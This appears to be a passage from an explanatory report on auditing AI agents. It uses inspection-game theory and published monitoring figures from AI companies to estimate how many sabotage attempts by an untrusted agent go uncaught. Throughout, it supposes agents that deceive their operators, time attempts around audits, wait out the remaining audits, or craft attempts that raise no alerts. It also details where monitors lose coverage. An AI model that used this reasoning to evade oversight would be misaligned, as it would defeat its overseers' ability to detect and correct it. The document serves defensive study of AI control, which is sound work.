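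At the leading AI companies, reading looks like the narrowest stage by far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that the companies have published about themselves. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one to two in every thousand transcripts, a rate between the two thresholds in the example above. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs went to further review, or 10 to 100 per million.

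Automated filters and AI summaries narrow down the flags before Anthropic's staff choose their 50 transcripts. If staff instead chose at random from all the flags, an attempt that raised a flag would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person, and *c* could not exceed that however good the monitor was. With the filtering, a blatant attempt presumably has a much better chance. That chance depends on how often the filters discard a genuine attempt, and the filters are themselves monitors with their own miss rates.

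False alarms may also make auditors worse at recognizing genuine alerts. In the million-episode example, an auditor reads about 1,250 alerts for each genuine one at the low threshold, compared with 126 at the high threshold. Someone who has dismissed a thousand alerts in a row will probably expect to dismiss the next. Axelsson cited research from power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security, and auditors employed only to read alerts may be more patient than engineers who also have a plant to run.

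A single figure for each stage also hides differences between attempts. Suppose half of all attempts are crude, and the monitor flags all of these and auditors recognise every one. The other half are subtle, and the monitor flags 60% of them and auditors recognise 20% of those they read. If the company monitors every episode, reads every alert and acts on every recognised attempt, it catches 56% of all attempts but only 12% of the subtle ones. The subtle figure is so low because the same qualities help an attempt get past both the monitor and the auditors.

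### Eleven months without coverage

Coverage gets the least attention of the five factors, perhaps because it sounds like routine engineering. An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers shows how completely it can fail. Anthropic began deploying models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

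The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached any review mechanism. With coverage at zero, the classifiers' accuracy made no difference. The danger in this case came from people who might ask a model for help, not from an agent acting by itself, but coverage and accuracy multiply in the same way in both cases.

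The usual evidence about a safeguard would not have exposed the problem. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping somebody make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Its listed safeguards included classifiers tested through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past them, and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers. But a bug bounty only measures how well a classifier works where it is running. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the 50,000 contractors, and by Anthropic's account many of those vendors could not have screened out somebody who wanted to build a weapon.

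After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the outside world. That seems reasonable, given that most of the conversations were short, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having missed little. The search also came months later, too late to block any misuse.

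Anthropic has since revised its February rating from very low to low. The Next Web also quotes it as seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An overseer can look for such gaps by sending a harmless test case along every route by which work reaches a model and checking that each case appears in the review queue. This tests a monitor's coverage, which is separate from its accuracy. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Jotautaitė (2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies check coverage and capability as separate claims, and also check whether the company can trust the monitors themselves. That trust needs checking because companies often build monitors from their own internal models.

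### How developers measure misses

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to audit random episodes that raised no alert, but this is impractical when attempts are rare. At the low threshold in the million-episode example, the monitor misses two attempts a day among about 990,000 unflagged episodes. Even if auditors used all 500 daily audits on unflagged episodes, they would find a missed attempt only about once in three years.

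Developers therefore test monitors on known attempts instead. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both write their own. With enough of these synthetic attacks, chance hardly affects the result. If a monitor flags 800 out of 1,000, the margin of error is about two and a half percentage points.

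The mix of attacks is a much bigger source of error. Suppose that 80% of the synthetic attacks are of familiar kinds, which the monitor flags 95% of the time, and the other 20% are of unfamiliar kinds, which it flags 20% of the time. Its overall miss rate is then 20%. If real attempts have the opposite mix, the same monitor's miss rate is 65%. The company can correct for this if it knows the real mix, but it would have to catch a representative sample of real attempts to find that out. It can't correct for kinds of attack that nobody has thought to simulate, because it has no measured flag rate for them.

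Recorded incidents are real, but they include only attempts that somebody noticed, so they probably lean towards the obvious. Synthetic attacks can be too easy too. METR cautions that few of the agents in its test skilfully tried to hide what they were doing, and that its results may not hold for agents that do so more consistently. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitoring. Red-teaming should turn up some kinds of attempt missing from the test set, but the resulting miss rate then depends on how inventive the red team was.

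A false-positive rate can go out of date too. Suppose the large company gives its agents a new tool, and harmless work with it looks odd enough to raise the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. Alerts double to about 1,000 a day, auditors read half of them, and the share of attempts they read falls from 40% to 20%. The miss rate hasn't changed, so a company that tested its monitor only on synthetic attacks wouldn't notice the drop.

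Developers publish only some of the figures needed to estimate how often a person will see an attack. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That is a good sign, but if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour, it is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtler cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

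GovAI asks companies to report what share of their models' output they monitor in each type of use, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. An outsider could multiply these three figures to estimate the catch rate, at least for attempts that resemble the synthetic ones. GovAI also asks for the time between an attack and its detection.

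## When to inspect: games with few inspections and many chances to violate

An audit can catch an attempt only if it falls on an episode that contains one. A company that can audit ten of its 2,000 daily episodes therefore has to decide when to use those audits. If it always audited the first ten episodes of the day, an agent that worked this out could behave well during those ten and break the rules afterwards. Arms inspectors faced the same problem during the Cold War, and the theory of *inspection games* grew out of it. In these games, an inspector can look only a few times, while an opponent has many chances to break the rules.

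### From arms control to ticket inspectors

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events from a longer series. The inspector might check items from an assembly line to enforce a limit on military production, or investigate tremors to enforce a nuclear test ban, since any tremor could be an earthquake or a forbidden explosion. A state that wants to cheat can choose when to do so, and ordinary statistical sampling doesn't account for this because it assumes that nobody is trying to avoid the sample.

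Both sides do best to be unpredictable, because any fixed choice by one gives the other a reason to change. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the operator €1.50. If the inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and the checks would waste money. If they checked nobody, passengers would stop paying and checks would be worthwhile again.

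The solution is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts at random, with probabilities that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. Here the inspectors check one passenger in 20. A fare dodger then pays an average of €3 in fines per trip, the same as the ticket price, so dodging brings no advantage. One passenger in 40 travels without a ticket, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

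Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, which made the checks less random than they looked.

Arms-control officials have often objected to game theorists' assumption that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that a state has good reason to comply is to work out what it would gain from cheating. Developers who believe their model is aligned can give the same reason for planning for an untrusted agent.

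### A game in which a catch ends everything

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a version that fits an agent with many attempts unusually well. The game has *n* periods, and the inspector can inspect in *m* of them. The violator intends up to *k* violations, at most one per period. An inspection during a violation always detects it and ends the game. If there is no inspection, the violation succeeds, the violator keeps the reward, and play continues. The violator can see each inspection, so both sides know how many are left.

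For an AI company, a period is an episode, an inspection is an audit and a violation is an attempt. Ending the game at the first catch corresponds to withdrawing the agent the first time the company catches it.

Suppose that for each successful violation, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. (Von Stengel also allows unequal rewards, because the theft that completes the material for a nuclear bomb is worth more than the earlier ones.) If a violation is caught, the violator loses a penalty *b* and the inspector gains *b*. With *b* = 1 the penalty equals the reward, and with *b* = 0 a caught violator loses only the chance to violate again.

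Let *v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) be the *value* of the game, meaning the inspector's average result when both sides play as well as they can. One period then looks like this from the inspector's side:

| | Other side complies | Other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | *b* |
| Inspector does not inspect | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) − 1 |

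Three of the four cells contain the value of a shorter game, so one can solve the shortest games first and work upwards. In a game with two periods, one inspection, one intended violation and no penalty, an immediate violation gives the inspector 0 if he inspects and −1 if he does not. If he inspects at once and the other side waits, it can violate uninspected in the second period, and he gets −1. If neither acts in the first period, an inspection is certain in the second, so the other side complies and the result is 0. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability one half, and the violation then succeeds half the time. Putting these values into the table for three periods gives an inspection probability of one in three for the first period.

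Von Stengel found a formula for games of any length. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *n*, and define

*W*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0) × *b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1) × *b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)

*U*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) + C(*n* − 2, *m*) + … + C(*n* − *k*, *m*)

The value of the game is then

*v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = −*U*(*n*, *m*, *k*) / *W*(*n*, *m*)

and the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

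*p* = *W*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *W*(*n*, *m*)

These apply while there are some inspections left, but fewer than the remaining periods.

### Ten periods and three inspections

With no penalty, *W*(*n*, *m*) is C(*n*, *m*) and *p* is *m*/*n*. For ten periods and three inspections, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 3/10. If he does, the probability for the second period is 2/9, and if he doesn't, it is 3/9. This is the same as choosing three of the ten periods uniformly at random.

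A single violation succeeds with probability 84/120, or 0.7. If the other side violates as often as it can, it could in principle succeed seven times, but it would have to avoid all three inspections each time:

| Violations so far | Chance that all have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 7 | 1% |

These chances add up to an average of 1.75 undetected violations. That is only two and a half times the average when the other side intends one violation, even though it now intends seven. Each violation counts only if all the earlier ones succeeded. The risk of detection also grows with every period that passes without an inspection, because the same three inspections are left for fewer periods.

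If a catch did not end the game, seven violations would produce an average of 4.9 undetected ones (7 × 0.7). The difference between this and 1.75 comes entirely from stopping the violator at the first catch. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis analysed a version in which play continues after a catch and found that the value grows in proportion to the number of violations.

The figure of 1.75 also has a simple formula,

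(*n* − *m*)/(*m* + 1)

because three inspections divide the seven uninspected periods into four stretches: one before the first inspection, two between inspections and one after the last. With the inspections placed at random, each stretch is 7/4 periods long on average. A violator who starts immediately gets the first stretch. For the large company with a million episodes and 500 audits a day, the formula gives about 1,995. An agent that made an attempt in every episode could therefore expect nearly 2,000 undetected ones before the first catch if the company chose its audits at random and every audit was perfect.

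### Why the inspector need not know what is planned

The formula for *p* contains *n*, *m* and *b*, but not *k*, so the best schedule is the same whether the other side intends one violation or as many as it can manage.

In the table above, the inspector learns after every period whether a violation has just succeeded. A real inspector can't know this about a period he didn't inspect, but he can still follow his schedule because it doesn't depend on how many violations are still to come. If the other side has already done everything it planned, all schedules are equally good, so he loses nothing by continuing. A company likewise doesn't have to guess how many acts of sabotage an agent is planning or how many have already succeeded.

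Dresher came close to this result in 1962. He solved the game for a single violation and for the largest possible number, but calculated only the values. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had also calculated the inspection probabilities, he would most likely have noticed that they were the same in both games. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive explanation of the match but found none better than the algebra. Without a penalty, though, the reason is fairly easy to see, because choosing the inspection periods uniformly at random gives a violator no reason to prefer one period over another.

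The result depends on a condition about payoffs. The penalty for each violation has to be the same multiple of the reward that the violation would have brought. Von Stengel proved that if this fails, the best schedule does depend on *k*. With two periods and one inspection left, for example, the inspector should inspect with probability

1/(2 + penalty/reward)

If the reward for a violation and the penalty for being caught are both 1, the inspector should inspect with a probability of one third. If the reward is 10 and the penalty is still 1, the probability rises to 48%. An inspector who didn't know which violation came next therefore wouldn't know how often to inspect.

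The condition probably doesn't hold for AI agents in general. A company withdraws an agent it catches, whether the agent was stealing the customer database or slightly weakening a test, so the penalty stays the same while the reward varies. But the condition always holds if the penalty is zero, because zero is the same multiple of every reward. If an agent loses only its later attempts when caught, the company can choose its audits at random, without considering how many attempts are coming or which ones matter most to the agent.

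### Announcing the schedule in advance

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, showed that an inspector can benefit from announcing in advance how often he will randomly inspect. The other side can hardly announce that it will cheat, because it has promised to comply.

Von Stengel extended the idea to repeated violations. The inspector announces the probability of an inspection, but not the result of the draw, and commits to that probability by using a device that everyone can check, such as a roulette wheel. The probability is the same as before, but the other side now complies as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every remaining period until it has made its *k* violations.

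In the ordinary game, some violations must occur, because an inspector who was sure of compliance would stop inspecting, and the other side would then gain by violating. An inspector who has committed to a schedule keeps inspecting even when he is sure of compliance. His schedule makes the other side indifferent between complying and violating, and inspecting very slightly more often would make complying strictly better.

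Announcing the schedule can greatly benefit the inspector when a caught violation is bad for both sides. It usually is, because any violation means that the inspections failed to deter. Suppose a caught violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one, and the violator loses as much when caught as he would have gained by succeeding, so that *b* is 1. With ten periods and three inspections, announcing the schedule reduces the inspector's expected loss from 2.10 to 1.19 without increasing the number of inspections.

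A promise to audit at a set rate is hard to keep. If the audits deter violations, they find nothing, and sooner or later someone looking for budget cuts will question the need for them. Munich's treasurer judged inspectors by the fines they collected, so a system in which everybody paid and nobody was fined would have looked like the worst result. A company could make its promise more credible by publishing its audit rate and letting an outsider check the random draws.

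### Inspections that miss violations

Von Stengel assumes that an inspection never misses a violation and leaves errors for later work, but auditors do miss some. At the invented software company, auditors recognize 60% of the attempts they audit and act on 90% of those they recognize, so they catch 54% of audited attempts.

Missed violations first matter for deterrence. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the equilibrium for a single period in which an inspection detects a violation with probability λ. If the profit from an undetected violation is *l* and the fine is *f*, the inspector inspects with probability

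*l* / [λ × (*l* + *f*)]

If the profit from an undetected violation equals the fine for a detected one, an inspector who detects every violation he inspects needs to inspect half the time to deter violations. One who detects 80% needs to inspect 62.5% of the time, and one who detects half needs to inspect every time. If an inspector detects less than half, even constant inspection doesn't deter the violator, who still expects to profit.

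The same limit appears when the inspector has many periods and few inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, solved the game for a single intended violation and inspections that sometimes miss. If the miss rate is below

*b*/(1 + *b*)

the solution resembles Dresher's, and there is some chance that the other side never violates. If it is above that, the other side violates with certainty at some point. The inspector's best reply is then to inspect with probability *m*/*n*, whatever the payoffs and the exact miss rate. At the invented company, the chance of missing an attempt in an audited episode is 46%, so the agent would have to mind being caught at least 85% as much as it valued a success before audits could deter it. For an agent that doesn't mind at all, the limit is zero, and any chance of a miss puts the company above it.

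Misses also increase the number of violations that get through. With three inspections in ten periods and a 20% miss rate, the chance that a single violation succeeds rises from 70% to 76%. If the other side violates in every period and the inspector keeps to his random schedule, the average number of undetected violations before the first catch rises from 1.75 to 2.43. The effect is larger for repeated violations because, when an inspection misses one, the other side can continue and the inspector has one fewer inspection left.

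### Inspections that raise false alarms

According to *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), statistics became more necessary in these models when inspectors began checking states' accounts of their nuclear material. Measurements of material are never perfectly accurate, so a small discrepancy could be a theft or a measurement error.

False alarms undermine deterrence indirectly. Avenhaus considers an inspector who either carries out a check with a fixed false-alarm rate or does not check. Even if the check is good enough to deter, the other side doesn't always comply, because if it did, every alarm would be false and the inspector would do better to stop checking. So the equilibrium again includes some violations, and their frequency depends on how much the inspector loses from a false alarm. Suppose he loses 100 from an undetected violation, 50 from a detected one and 1 from a false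 alarm, and that his checks miss 20% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of those who comply. The other side then violates about one time in 800.

An announcement solves this problem too. In Avenhaus's second version, the inspector always checks and announces how sensitive the check will be. His best choice is the least sensitive check that still makes compliance worthwhile, because it keeps false alarms down, and the other side then complies. An AI company could do the equivalent by fixing its monitor's threshold in advance instead of relaxing it whenever false alarms become annoying.

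False alarms also make compliance less attractive when they hurt the inspected party. If the company withdrew an agent after every alert, including false alerts, the agent would have less to gain from behaving well. So the more false alarms hurt the agent, the lower the miss rate must be for the checks to deter violations.

### An agent that does not mind being stopped

States generally want to avoid sanctions and passengers want to avoid fines. Nobody knows whether an AI agent working against its operators would care about being withdrawn, and a developer can't safely assume that it would. If the agent doesn't care, *b* = 0.

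Without a penalty, the announced schedule in von Stengel's game still leads the agent to comply, but only until the last inspection. The agent waits because getting caught early would deprive it of the free periods after that inspection. There are 1.75 of these on average, which equals the number of undetected violations it could expect if it started immediately. The company sees perfect behaviour until its audits run out, then suffers as much harm on average as if the agent had not waited. If the audits never ran out, an indifferent agent would have no free periods to wait for.

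An agent that did mind being caught would call for a slightly different schedule. With *b* = 1, ten periods and three inspections, the probability of inspecting in the first period is 26% instead of 30%. It pays to hold inspections back, because the other side complies for certain once there are as many inspections left as periods. A company that doesn't know which kind of agent it has must choose between the two schedules. If it announces its choice and the agent intends up to seven violations, von Stengel's formulas give these averages for the number that go undetected:

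| Schedule | Agent minds a catch as much as it values a success | Agent does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| Three periods from a hat | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| The schedule for *b* = 1 | 1.19 | 2.15 |

The schedule for *b* = 1 does better on average only if the company thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that the agent minds. The hat gives the same result whether or not the agent minds, which is a good reason to use it when the company knows so little about the agent.

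These figures assume that the agent can count the inspections, and an agent that starts every episode afresh usually can't. With *b* = 1, hiding the inspections helps the overseer. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the two cases for a single violation. With two periods and one inspection, the violator's expected gain is a third of a success if they see whether the inspector has already come, and zero if they don't. With *b* = 0, the expected gain is half a success in both cases. So keeping audits secret reduces an agent's gains only if it has something to lose.

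### A steady rate when the number of episodes is unknown

Unlike an arms inspector, who may know that a treaty year has twelve months, a company doesn't know in the morning how many tasks its engineers will give the agent by the evening, so it can't calculate *m*/*n* as it goes along. If it can accept a short delay, it can draw ten episodes from the logs at the end of the day, an option that arms inspectors rarely have. Otherwise it can audit each episode with a fixed probability. For the invented company, a probability of 0.5% would give ten audits on an average day, though the number would be between about 4 and 16 on most days.

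Von Stengel suggests a similar change to the game, in which a treaty would set an overall frequency of inspections and a public device would make the random draws. A steady rate also means that the audits never run out, so the agent can't wait for episodes that have no chance of being audited.

Suppose the company audits each episode with probability *p*, and an audit of an attempt leads to a catch with probability *d*. Each attempt then has a chance *p* × *d* of being the last, so a series lasts 1/(*pd*) attempts on average. The company catches the last one, which leaves

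1/(*pd*) − 1

undetected attempts before it. This is the ratio *s*/*c* from the simple series, for the case in which every attempt either succeeds or ends in a catch. If some attempts fail unnoticed, they are included in the count although they do no harm.

With perfect audits of 30% of episodes, the formula gives 2.33. The ten-period game gave 1.75 at the same rate because it guaranteed three inspections, while independent draws can produce a long run without any. The difference shrinks in longer games, and with 300 inspections in 1,000 periods the average is also 2.33.

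*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) supports judging a steady procedure by how long it takes on average to raise an alarm if the other side violates, and how long if it complies. The paper studies an inspector who announces his procedure, can miss violations and raise false alarms, and faces an endless series of periods with payoffs that change steadily over time. Under these assumptions, he needs only those two figures to choose the best procedure. Statisticians call them *average run lengths*, and quality inspectors in factories use them too. A good procedure has a short run length for violations and a long one for compliance.

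At the invented company, *p* is 0.5% and *d* is 54%, so the agent could expect to make about 369 undetected attempts before auditors caught one. At 50 attempts a year, that would take more than seven years. If auditors also mistook one harmless episode in 100 for an attempt, they would make a false accusation every ten working days, or roughly 185 for each real attempt they caught.

Doing twice as many audits half as carefully would be a mistake if the agent minds being caught, even though doubling *p* and doubling *d* have the same effect on the number of undetected attempts. In the single-violation game, once the miss rate exceeds *b*/(1 + *b*), no number of inspections can deter a violation, because the violator would go ahead even if he knew an inspection was coming.

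In practice, a company would not choose all its audits blindly. When the invented company used the same ten daily audits to check the monitor's alerts, it caught 21% of attempts, and an agent could expect to make fewer than four undetected attempts before the first catch, instead of 369. This advantage lasts only while the agent's attempts keep raising alerts.

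## Which episodes to audit when the agent can adapt

An agent that adapts could make only attempts that the monitor doesn't flag, and audits of the monitor's alerts would then catch none of them. The invented software company therefore needs a way to choose which episodes to audit that works reasonably well whatever the agent does. Researchers have studied the same problem in hospital records, computer networks and credit-card fraud.

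### Random, ranked and mixed audits

If the company picks all ten of its daily audits at random, it audits 0.5% of episodes and catches 54% of the attempts in them, or 0.27% of all attempts. This rate is very low, but it doesn't depend on how good the monitor is or on where the agent makes its attempts.

The usual practice, which Tarre described at OpenAI, is to audit the most suspicious episodes first. This catches far more attempts if they resemble those in the monitor's tests, but it provides no guarantee about low-scoring attempts, because nobody looks at them.

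A mixture gives a weaker version of both:

| Use of the ten daily audits | Catch rate if attempts resemble the monitor's tests | Catch rate if attempts never raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| All on alerts | 21% | 0 |
| Eight on alerts, two at random | 17% | 0.05% |

With two random audits a day, an agent whose attempts never raised an alert would make about 1,850 attempts on average before the first catch. At 50 attempts a year, that would take 37 years. The company can raise the catch rate for some episodes by concentrating the random audits on them. Suppose that only 100 of the day's episodes touch the customer database or the billing software. Drawing both random audits from those 100 raises the catch rate there to about 1.1%, twenty times as high, but leaves the other 1,900 episodes with no random audits.

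A company can easily go too far in ranking alerts by the harm they might point to. Suppose it puts possible data theft first, then changes to billing code, then edits to tests. If the first two kinds fill all ten audits on a normal day, nobody reads the alerts about tests. An agent that knew the ranking would make its attempts in test edits, and even an agent that didn't would go uncaught for longer if it happened to favour them.

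The alternative is to choose episodes at random, giving dangerous kinds of work a higher chance of an audit and every kind worth attacking at least some chance. Game theory offers a way to set these probabilities.

### The audit game

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) modelled an organisation, such as a hospital, that checks whether its employees misuse patient records. The auditor can check only one of *n* targets, and chooses a probability *p*ᵢ of checking each target *i* and a punishment *x* for anyone the audit catches. The employee sees these choices and attacks the target with the best expected payoff. Blocki and colleagues assume that the policy is public, following the computer security principle that a defence should still work when everyone knows how it operates.

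If a successful attack on target *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to the employee without an audit and *A*ᵢ with one, the employee's expected payoff is

*p*ᵢ × (*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *U*ᵢ

The auditor also loses less from an attack that an audit finds than from one exposed another way, such as by a journalist. The threat of punishment causes the auditor a loss proportional to *x*, whether or not anybody breaks the rules, because harsh penalties make for a fearful workplace.

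Suppose an AI company can audit one of three episodes. An undetected success would be worth 10 to the agent in the first episode, 5 in the second and 2 in the third. An audited attempt would be worth nothing.

| Policy | Chance of auditing each episode | Agent's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.7 |
| Always the most valuable | 100%, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Best mix without punishment | 67%, 33%, 0 | 3.3 |
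| Best mix with a punishment of 10 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 0 |

The best mix without punishment makes the first two episodes equally attractive to the agent. If the company moved audits from one to the other, the agent would attack the one that lost them. The third episode gets no audits, as it would under a fixed ranking, but here that does no harm because even a guaranteed success there brings the agent only 2.

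For a given punishment, finding the best probabilities is a routine calculation. For each target, the auditor finds the best policy assuming that target is the employee's favourite, then chooses the best of these policies. Choosing the punishment at the same time is harder, because *p* and *x* are multiplied together and the auditor's result can rise and fall several times as *x* increases. Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that finds a policy as close to the best as the auditor wants in a reasonable time.

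The best mix leaves the agent indifferent between its options, and an indifferent agent might still attack. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) therefore assumes that people with equally good options choose whichever is worst for the auditor. In one example, half of all applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half a payment of 2, but anybody can claim the larger one. The penalty for a false claim is 4, so lying and honesty pay equally well if the auditor checks exactly 25% of the larger claims. At that rate, the auditor's worst result is 0.25 per applicant. At a slightly higher rate, everyone is honest and the result jumps to almost 1.88.

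In the same example, if the auditor can check no more than a quarter of all applicants, the budget is too small to rule out everybody claiming the larger payment, however the audits are divided. The auditor then does best to spend the whole budget on the larger claims and collect what penalties it can.

### Auditors who can check only some of the work

Most organisations have several auditors, and not all of them can check everything. A manager may audit only direct subordinates, and a specialist in privacy may not understand financial records. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to cover this. Each auditor can check one target and has a list of targets they cannot check.

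Under these limits, if only two auditors can check a certain five targets, the audit probabilities of those five can't add up to more than 2. An AI company with three security engineers and one machine-learning researcher might depend on the researcher for every audit of a training experiment. Hiring a fourth security engineer then wouldn't raise the chance that those experiments are audited, and an agent that adapts would have a good reason to prefer that work.

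The number of such rules can grow exponentially with the number of auditors. Blocki and colleagues argue that the number usually stays manageable in practice, because organisations can group similar targets together and most auditors have their own area. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, using the rules also cut their program's running time from 234 minutes to 81.

### A hospital with 30,000 alerts a day

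In these games, the auditor knows exactly which targets there are, but in practice the number of alerts varies from day to day. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers can investigate. An alert might mean that an employee has opened a colleague's or neighbour's record, but most alerts have an innocent explanation.

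In Yan and colleagues' model, each potential violator is an employee who may open one patient's record without good reason. This raises an alert of a certain type with a known probability. Each type has its own audit cost, and the hospital has a total audit budget. The hospital knows from past logs how many alerts of each type harmless work tends to produce, but not how many will arrive on a given day.

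A complete policy would specify which alerts to audit for every possible combination of numbers, and there are far too many combinations for that. Yan and colleagues therefore give the hospital two simpler choices:

- a cap on how much of the budget can go to each type, which stays fixed
- a set of orders in which to go through the types, with a probability for each order

Every day the hospital draws an order at random. The auditors start with the first type and read its alerts until they reach the cap or run out, then go on to the next type, and stop when the budget is gone. An employee who faces a chance *q* of an audit has an expected payoff of

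(1 − *q*) × reward − *q* × penalty − cost of trying

Each employee picks the record with the highest payoff. The hospital tries to make the sum of these best payoffs as small as possible.

Finding the exact best policy is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Yan and colleagues proved this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose there is exactly one alert of each type, the hospital can use only one order, and each employee can gain from only one type. Setting the caps then means choosing which types to audit. The budget corresponds to the weight the bag can carry, and each type corresponds to an item whose weight is the amount of budget needed to audit it and whose value is the number of employees the audit stops. Any fast method for setting the caps would therefore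 also solve every knapsack problem quickly. The orders add to the difficulty, since seven types can be ordered in 5,040 ways and 20 types in more than two quintillion.

Yan and colleagues settled for an approximation. Their method starts with high caps, lowers them as long as that helps, and adds promising orders one at a time. In a small test where they could also find the exact answer, the method came within 1% of the best result on average while checking about 2.5% of the possible caps.

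That test had five employees, eight records and four types of alert, with about 19 alerts per period in total. Each audit cost 1. The employees' best total payoff was 12.29 when the hospital could do two audits, 3.27 with six, −0.45 with eight and −8.16 with 20. A negative total means that violations cost the employees more than they bring, so anybody free to stay out would do so. The best policy mixed four orders at every budget. With eight audits, it allowed up to three for each of types 1 and 2 and up to two for each of types 3 and 4, and it used these orders:

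| Order of types | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 46% |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 33% |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 13% |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 8% |

On a typical day that uses the first order, the auditors would read two alerts of type 4, three of type 1 and two of type 3, and then have time for one of type 2. Type 4 brings the largest reward and usually comes first, but every type comes last on some days.

The reason for this particular mixture becomes clear from the chance of an audit at which a violation stops paying. It follows from the formula above, with the test's penalty of 4 and its cost of 0.4 for trying:

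| Type | Reward | Alerts per period | Break-even chance of an audit | Share read in an average period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 6 | 41% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5 | 43% | 42% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4 | 45% | 43% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 47% | 46% |

The policy brings every alert type close to its break-even point. The real chances of an audit are slightly higher than those in the last column, because quiet periods raise them more than busy periods lower them. A fixed ranking would lead auditors to read far more type 4 alerts than needed and too few of the lowest-ranked alerts.

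If employees faced no penalty for getting caught, the break-even chances would rise to between 88% and 91%. The hospital would have to read about 17 of the 19 alerts, instead of about eight, to make violations unprofitable.

Yan and colleagues then tested the method on Vanderbilt's records from 28 workdays in 2017, with seven types of alert and a sample of 50 employees and 50 patients. They compared it with three simpler policies. The first used the method's caps but drew the order of types at random. The second drew the caps at random but used the best orders for them. The third was to always start with the most valuable type and read as many of its alerts as possible before moving to the next.

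Their method did best. Random caps generally came second, and the fixed ranking tended to do very badly because employees could predict it. With 90 audits a day, fewer than a quarter of the average number of alerts, their method made every violation unprofitable. The results were similar for 1,000 credit applications. With only 20 audits a day, though, their method gave none to four of the seven types, including the three least valuable.

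These results depend on rewards and penalties that Yan and colleagues chose themselves, and they didn't test how much other values would change the outcome. They also assumed that each violation happens in an instant. A real violation may take several steps, which would give the hospital more chances to interrupt it.

### An adversary that watches the alerts

Yan and colleagues' policy plans for one period at a time and sets the order of alert types before the day's alerts arrive. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) allows both sides to react as events unfold. The adversary knows which alerts are waiting, which ones the defender has investigated before, and the probabilities in the defender's policy, but not the result of the current random draw. The defender sees only the alerts. An attack can raise several alerts at once, and the defender detects it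 by investigating any one of them.

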